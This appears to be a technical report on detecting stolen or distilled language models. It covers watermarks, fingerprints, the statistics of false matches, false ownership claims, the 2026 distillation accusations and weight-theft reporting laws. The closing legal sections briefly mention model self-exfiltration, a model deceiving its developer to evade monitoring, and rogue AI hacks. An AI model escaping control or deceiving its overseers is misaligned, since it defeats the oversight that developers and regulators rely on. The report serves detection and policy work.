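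Suppose the proxy gives "total" a probability of 0.5, "sum" 0.4 and "banana" 0.0001, and that "total" and "banana" are green. If L is 0.5 and λ is 64, "total" gains 16, "sum" loses 12.8 and "banana" gains 0.003. A plain red-green watermark would boost "banana" as much as "total". The method also has little effect when only one word fits. For example, if the proxy gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.99 and the word is red, L is at most 0.01, so "Canberra" loses no more than about 0.6.

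The scores estimate how much training on each token would raise the proxy's probability of choosing green tokens. The estimate assumes that changes to all the token scores are equally easy to learn, which is strictly true only if training changes just the model's final layer.

To test a suspect, the developer gives it n pieces of text and measures g, the average probability that its next token is green. With text access, g is simply the share of green tokens among those it produces. The p-value is at most

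exp(−2n(g − 0.5)²)

For 20,000 pieces of text, a green share of 51% gives a bound of 0.018, and 52% gives about 1 in 9 million.

Xu and colleagues tested the method mainly on school mathematics problems. The teacher had 7 billion weights, the proxy was a 3-billion-weight Qwen, and the student was a Qwen or Llama of the same size as the proxy. In one comparison at equal teacher accuracy, the p-value was 0.01 with their method and 0.09 with the plain watermark. In the most realistic test, the student was a Llama, and the developer had only the student's text and didn't know exactly which answers the student had trained on. The method identified 55% of 100 marked students without flagging any of 100 unmarked ones, compared with 24% for the plain watermark.

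Marking made the teacher's answers much worse. In that test the teacher solved only 67% of the problems, compared with about 80% under a weaker mark. At the strength Xu and colleagues used to study mixed training data, it solved 52%. No company would accept such losses for all its customers, and Xu and colleagues suggest marking only the answers sent to accounts that already look suspicious. The customer may then mix these with unmarked answers from other accounts, which weakens the evidence.

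The fingerprint is part of the serving software, so it does nothing to reveal the student of a stolen model.

### When the teacher left no mark

A developer without a watermark can train some innocent models and some students, then see which group the suspect resembles. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, call these shadow models. Some learn from the teacher's full reasoning and others only from the correct answers. The auditor measures how well each predicts the teacher's reasoning, then uses these scores to convert the suspect's score into a p-value. In a preliminary test with a Qwen teacher and small Llama suspects, the method caught every student at a significance level of 0.02, which would allow about one innocent model in 50 to be flagged. In a real case, the auditor would have to guess the suspect's starting model and training data, and a bad guess could make an innocent model look guilty.

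Comparing a suspect model with its own earlier version may be easier. If a company's new model is much closer to one teacher's habits than its previous model was, that teacher becomes a plausible source. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) uses such comparisons to decide whether the newer version had a teacher and, if so, which one. The researchers warn that model lineages are badly entangled, since candidate teachers may have learned from each other. A student can also pick up a teacher's habits from answers posted on the web, even if nobody queried the teacher for training data.

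### Students with a related starting point

A student can look like a copy if it and the developer's model both started from the same open-weight model. Their weights will then match closely, and the student's answers may also contain the watermark from the developer's model. Subtracting the shared model's weights from both should distinguish a student from a copy.

Suppose a weight is 0.40 in the shared model, 0.44 in the developer's model, 0.443 in one suspect and 0.396 in another. The changes from the shared model are +0.04 for the developer's model, +0.043 for the first suspect and −0.004 for the second. If this pattern holds across millions of weights, the first suspect is a copy, and the second was probably trained independently, starting from the shared model.

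The separation may be less clean for a student trained heavily on the developer's answers, since it was learning similar behaviour from the same starting weights. Yang and colleagues also cite research in which a teacher passed on behavioural traits through training data with no meaningful language, but only when teacher and student shared starting weights. The developer should therefore train some students from the shared model and measure how closely their changes align with its own.

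### Combining the tests

The developer should first send unique test strings to the suspect model and search the official logs for them, to rule out a relay. If it can get the suspect's weights, it should compare them with its own next, because weights distinguish a copy from a distilled student far better than text does. If it only has access to text, it should try its secret prompts, then look for watermarks, and treat general similarity only as a reason to investigate further.

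| Results | What they point to |
|---|---|
| Weights match in the part that only the developer produced | Copy |
| Weights match only through a shared open-weight model, and the watermark appears in the text | Student built on that model |
| Weights don't match, and the watermark appears in the text | Student |
| Weights don't match, and there is no watermark or unusual similarity | Independent model, or a student with too faint a trace |
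| Text only: secret prompts work, and the strings are missing from complete logs | Copy |
| Text only: secret prompts fail, but a mark trained into the weights appears faintly | Open: a heavily fine-tuned copy, or a student |
| Text only: answers are merely similar | Open: a copy, a student or an independent model |

Planted replies to secret prompts are evidence of a copy because a customer collecting ordinary answers would almost never send those prompts, so a student trained on the answers is unlikely to learn the replies. Their absence is much weaker evidence against a copy, since fine-tuning can erase them. A positive result on the training-order test should also point to a copy, because a student never sees the developer's training examples in their original order. Developers should check both expectations on students they have distilled themselves before relying on them.

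A developer could also use two watermarks to help tell whether a student model learned from its official service or from a stolen copy. It would train one watermark into the weights and have its serving software add another with a different key. Text from the official service would carry both, while text from a stolen copy would normally carry only the first. A student with both watermarks therefore learned from the official service. A student with only the first may have learned from a stolen copy, but the second could also have faded during distillation, so the developer would need to know how well each one survives it.

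### The accusations of 2026

The large distillation cases made public in 2026 all involved distilling models through official services, not from stolen weights. In February, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said that others had distilled their models, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and Google described an attack that used 100,000 queries to Gemini. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic blamed Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. The White House made a similar accusation in an April memo.

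In September, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, went further in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also made specific claims about training, including that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

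The evidence in these accusations is account activity. Anthropic's figures count accounts and exchanges, and the agencies describe shared subscriptions, proxy services and requests spread across several providers. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists warning signs of the same kind, including use around the clock without idle periods and new subscriptions that quickly reach their limits.

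Account records can show that someone collected many answers, and sometimes who did, but not which model, if any, trained on them. If Anthropic's 16 million exchanges averaged 500 answer tokens each, they contained eight billion answer tokens. That would be about 0.05% of a 15-trillion-token pretraining run, but it could be a large share of the fine-tuning data, where a watermark would be much easier to detect. If Anthropic had watermarked the answers, it could test for the watermark directly in Kimi K3, whose weights are public.

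In the advisory, the agencies list the models they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, months after R1 came out. Either the dates are wrong, or the agencies are counting later versions of DeepSeek's models. These are allegations by one side, and the accused firms may dispute both whose accounts they were and how the answers were used.

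## Deciding whether a match is good enough to act on

Suppose a developer tests 20,000 endpoints, one of which is running its stolen model. The test catches 90% of copies and wrongly flags one unrelated model in 1,000. It will probably flag the copy, but it will also flag about 20 of the 19,999 unrelated endpoints. The probability that any one flagged endpoint is the copy is therefore only

0.9 / (0.9 + 20) = 4.3%

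The test is good, but the result is poor because the base rate is so low, with only one copy among every 20,000 suspects.

A second test helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first test's. Suppose it also catches 90% of copies but wrongly flags only one unrelated model in 10,000. Both tests will flag the copy with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. Of the 20 unrelated endpoints that the first test is expected to flag, the second will also flag an average of 20 × 0.0001 = 0.002. An endpoint flagged by both tests is therefore the copy with a probability of 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.002), or about 99.8%. However, requiring both flags raises the chance of missing the copy from 10% to 19%.

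A good lead can raise the probability that a match is real almost as much as a second test can. If the developer's network logs show that the weights went to a small host with 20 suitable servers, the base rate is one in 20, and a server flagged by the first test alone has about a 98% chance of running the weights.

These figures assume that one of the suspects is a copy. If the developer thinks there is only a 10% chance of that, an endpoint flagged once in the 20,000-endpoint search has less than a 0.5% chance of being a copy, though one flagged twice independently still has about a 98% chance.

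### When two tests make the same mistakes

The second test wrongly flags about two of the 20,000 endpoints. Those two are almost certainly not among the first test's 20 false alarms if the tests' errors are independent, but they may well be if something about certain models causes false alarms in both tests.

| Share of the first test's false alarms that the second repeats | Unrelated endpoints with two flags | Probability that an endpoint with two flags is the copy |
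|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (independent errors) | 0.002 | 99.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 1 in 10 (the most these rates allow) | 2 | 29% |

Tests tend to share errors when they measure similar things. LLMmap and ZeroPrint both examine a model's ordinary answers, so a model distilled from the developer's could falsely match on both. A secret prompt and a text watermark depend on separate random choices by the developer, so an unrelated model that happens to pass one is no more likely to pass the other. The developer can check for shared errors by running two tests on the same set of unrelated models and seeing whether the same models trigger false alarms on both.

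Relays are a bigger problem because they serve the developer's own model, so no text test will reject them. If 50 of the 20,000 endpoints were relays, about 40 would get two flags, and the probability that an endpoint with two flags was the stolen copy would fall to about 2%. The developer should rule out relays before relying on these probabilities.

### Fixing the threshold before the test

The more endpoints a developer tests, the stronger a match has to be to be convincing. The simplest adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable risk of a false alarm by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm across 20,000 endpoints below 5%, the developer would need a p-value below 0.05 / 20,000, or 2.5 in a million. For a watermark, that means a z-score of about 4.6. For ten Chain & Hash prompts, cautiously assuming that each has a 1 in 256 chance of matching by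 luck, the developer would need four correct answers instead of the two that Russinovich and colleagues require.

The count of tests has to include every one that could have led to an accusation, even those that found nothing. Weekly scans for a year would add up to about a million tests. Correcting for the number of tests is unnecessary in a first screening, where 20 false alarms only mean 20 more endpoints to examine.

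The developer should also decide in advance how many answers to collect. If it checks the results ten times during collection and stops as soon as the p-value drops below 0.05, it will wrongly flag an unrelated model almost 20% of the time.

A threshold set using one kind of text may also let through too many false positives on another, as Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*. A similarity test may have the same problem if the developer sets its threshold using small open-weight models and then applies the test to commercial services with long system prompts.

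A developer can use unrelated models as controls to estimate a test's false-positive rate, but there are too few of them to confirm a very low rate. If a test flags none of n unrelated models, the developer can be 95% confident that the false-positive rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below one in 1,000 would take 3,000 unrelated models, and one in 10,000 would take 30,000, probably more than anyone has trained independently. To support a rate that low, the developer has to calculate it from randomness it introduced itself, such as a watermark key, a shuffled training order or random starting weights. Controls are still useful for these tests because they can expose a faulty assumption, such as that unrelated models rarely give the planted answers.

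### What a negative result is worth

If the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that an endpoint is running a copy, a negative result from a test that catches 90% of copies lowers that chance to about 9%. At ZeroPrint's LeafBench detection rate of 37%, a negative result would lower it only to 39%.

A search that finds nothing is even weaker evidence, because the result also depends on where the developer looked. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a copy exists, and a 30% chance that any such copy is on one of the endpoints it searches. If its test detects 90% of the copies it checks, the search has only a 27% chance of finding an existing copy. Finding nothing then lowers the probability that a copy exists from 50% to 42%.

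The 90% figure should come from copies like the one the developer expects to find. The developer can measure it by putting quantized and fine-tuned versions of an older model behind ordinary-looking endpoints, then asking a search team that doesn't know the addresses to find them.

### Accusers who make false claims

Anyone judging an accusation has to consider that the accuser may be dishonest. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu and Zhang, 2023) showed that an accuser could win a case against a model that nobody had copied. The false claims rely on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model respond in a chosen way. Some of these also work on models that the designer has never seen. If the accuser registers such inputs as its fingerprint, a rival's independent model may give the expected answers and appear to be stolen. The false claims always succeeded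 against ownership tests of the general kind studied in the paper, including a claim against Amazon's Rekognition, a commercial image-analysis service.

Newer methods have had the same weakness. *FIT-Print* (2025) tested three fingerprinting methods against false claims, and independent models looked about as close to the accuser's model as real copies did, or closer.

A dated deposit only partly solves this problem. It stops an accuser from choosing prompts to fit a rival's model after seeing it, but these prompts can still work on models built after the accuser registered them. So the judge should also try the fingerprint on unrelated models that the accuser didn't choose. If those models match too, a match with the rival's model doesn't show that it was stolen.

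This check is especially important for LLMPrint, whose prompts come from an automated search, because a dishonest developer could search for prompts that affect most models in the same way. Chain & Hash is less vulnerable to this because the hash determines the answers.

### What the critique of membership inference means for stolen weights

Membership inference tests whether a model was trained on a particular text, usually by checking whether the model assigns that text an unusually high probability. Copyright owners have considered using it in court, and the problems with using it as evidence there also affect claims about stolen weights.

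*On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found that membership inference tests often flag examples that a model never trained on but that closely resemble its training data. An accused company could discredit the auditor by showing a judge or jury how often the test makes this mistake.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) raised a more basic objection in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*. To convince a third party, the claimant has to show that the result would be unlikely if the model had never trained on the text. That would require comparison models trained on the same data without that text, but the claimant doesn't know what else was in the training data and can't afford to retrain a large model.

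They consider three other kinds of evidence sound. A data owner can put random strings, called canaries, into its documents and check whether the model favours them over similar strings that the owner didn't use. The owner can also watermark the documents or get the model to reproduce them.

More recent experiments support the criticism. Ertan and colleagues tried nine membership inference tests on a fine-tuned Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The tests detected unmodified training text but did much worse when the model had been trained on paraphrases instead. They conclude that membership inference is not enough on its own for copyright audits.

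The objection about comparison models also applies to similarity tests such as LLMmap and ZeroPrint, because two models trained separately on the same data can look related, as the Pythia models did.

Tests based on the developer's own random choices largely avoid the problem. Planted answers picked by a hash work much like canaries. The training-order test is formally a kind of membership inference, but its p-value comes from the developer's shuffling, so the test doesn't require a model trained without the data.

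### What would persuade an outsider

The developer's own report of a match is weak evidence, because the developer chose the test and has an interest in the result. A neutral laboratory could repeat the test with the suspect mixed in among 19 unrelated models and a few known copies, all unlabeled. The results on the other models would show how often the test was right. The laboratory should also receive any secrets the developer deposited before the loss and check them against the dated hashes.

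An endpoint's operator can switch models overnight, so the original test may be impossible to repeat. The developer should keep every prompt and every complete answer, including failed attempts, along with the time, settings and network address. Depositing a hash of this record on the same day would show that nobody edited it later.

Disclosing a fingerprint can make it unusable in future cases. A Chain & Hash claimant, for example, can't reveal only three of its ten prompts, because each answer depends on all ten. A developer that expects several disputes should plant several separate sets of prompts and disclose one set at a time. Showing a set only to the neutral laboratory, under a confidentiality agreement, may let the developer use it again, although the operator of the suspect endpoint will still have seen the prompts.

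Documents may matter more than any of these tests. Ertan and colleagues note that in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a 2025 US copyright case about training on books, the court relied entirely on documents and the company's admissions, with no technical analysis of the model. In a theft case, the equivalent evidence would be transfer logs, access records, contracts and the testimony of whoever copied the file.

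### How much evidence each step needs

The probability a developer needs before acting depends on the consequences. If acting against a real copy would do an amount of good G, and acting against an innocent party would do an amount of harm H, acting makes sense when the probability of a copy is above

H / (H + G)

If finding the copy is worth 100 times the effort of a few more queries, running them is justified when the probability that the suspect is the copy exceeds about 1%, so even a suspect at 4% is worth testing again. If a false public accusation does 20 times as much harm as a correct one does good, making the accusation is justified only when that probability exceeds about 95%.

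| Step | Harm if the suspect is innocent | Reasonable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Further testing | A few dollars, and perhaps some secret prompts | One flag |
| Asking a host to preserve a disk | Small, if nobody opens it without legal authority | A flag and a specific lead, or two independent flags, with relays ruled out |
| Asking a host to cut off a customer | A lawful business goes offline | Two independent flags, with relays and distilled students ruled out |
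| Public accusation | Lasting damage to the accused and to the accuser's credibility | Matching weights or planted answers, confirmed by a neutral tester |
| Legal claim | Heavy costs for both sides | The same, with records of how the weights left and who received them |

The accuser in the Solar dispute went public with a similarity score that lacked proper controls, and apologised within days.

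In a US civil case, the court first has to find the technical evidence reliable enough to admit, under a 1993 Supreme Court ruling that Ertan and colleagues cite. The claim then normally has to be more likely true than not, which sounds easier to meet than 95%. Even a perfect match shows only what the defendant is running, and the defendant may have bought the weights from someone else without knowing they were stolen.

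In an emergency, the developer should act on a lower probability of a match, especially when it can reverse the step. If an agent on a rented server is attacking hospitals, pausing that server for an hour is reasonable even if the evidence is too weak to support an accusation. The server's provider can also act because of the attack, whichever model is behind it.

### When the developer has to tell a government

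A developer may have to report lost weights before it has found any copy. The rules in California, New York and the European Union differ mainly in whether someone must be hurt before the developer has to report.

The enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) makes the theft or escape of weights reportable only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The final New York text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same condition. Both laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers the most capable general-purpose models, lists "(self-)exfiltration of model weights" as a serious cybersecurity breach, whether or not anyone is injured.

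| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Voluntary |
| When lost weights are reportable | If death or bodily injury results | If death or bodily injury results | If the loss is a serious cybersecurity breach |
| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | Determining that it happened, or learning enough for a reasonable belief | Becoming aware of the model's involvement, including a reasonable suspicion that it led to the breach |
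| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | Five days |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Who receives the usual report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |

If a developer learned that its weights had been stolen, and nobody had been hurt, it would probably not have to report the theft to California or New York. A signatory of the EU code would have to report it within five days. Read literally, the 24-hour rules wouldn't require a report either, because they apply only to a "critical safety incident", and a weight theft counts as one only if it has injured someone.

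The state laws have other reporting triggers that might apply to an escape. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring is reportable even if no one is injured, as long as the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Harm from a catastrophic risk is also reportable. The laws define such a risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from certain kinds of incident, including a model evading its developer's control.

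An earlier, broader version of New York's RAISE Act listed unauthorised access to weights as an example of a reportable incident, according to Mondaq's *New York’s RAISE Act*. The governor signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that it aligned key definitions with California's. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first failure to report and $3 million for later ones, although the penalty clause names only large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

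California may widen its rules. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 didn't cover the OpenAI hack, and that Scott Wiener, the law's author, calls this a mistake. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants the law to "be amended to expand safeguards". *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that the state published recommendations for further legislation on November 18, 2026, including ways to respond to emergencies. These are proposals and don't change the reporting duty.

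The EU code's wording fits an escape better than a theft by people, because its test is whether the model's involvement led to the breach. But the code lists both kinds of exfiltration, so a cautious signatory would report either. The first report can have gaps if the developer says what it doesn't yet know. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. If a copy stays outside the developer's control, the updates could presumably continue for years. The developer must also keep its records for at least five years.

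Developers can decline to sign the code and comply with the EU's AI Act in other ways (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The Act still requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and it gave the European Commission enforcement powers over them from August 2, 2026.

A single flag from a search of 20,000 endpoints, which has a 4% probability of being a true match, would hardly amount to a reasonable suspicion under the EU code. Two independent flags with relays ruled out probably would, as would internal logs showing that the weights had left the developer's systems. Both states exempt reports of critical safety incidents from public-records requests, but that exemption doesn't clearly cover a voluntary report of a theft that has injured nobody.
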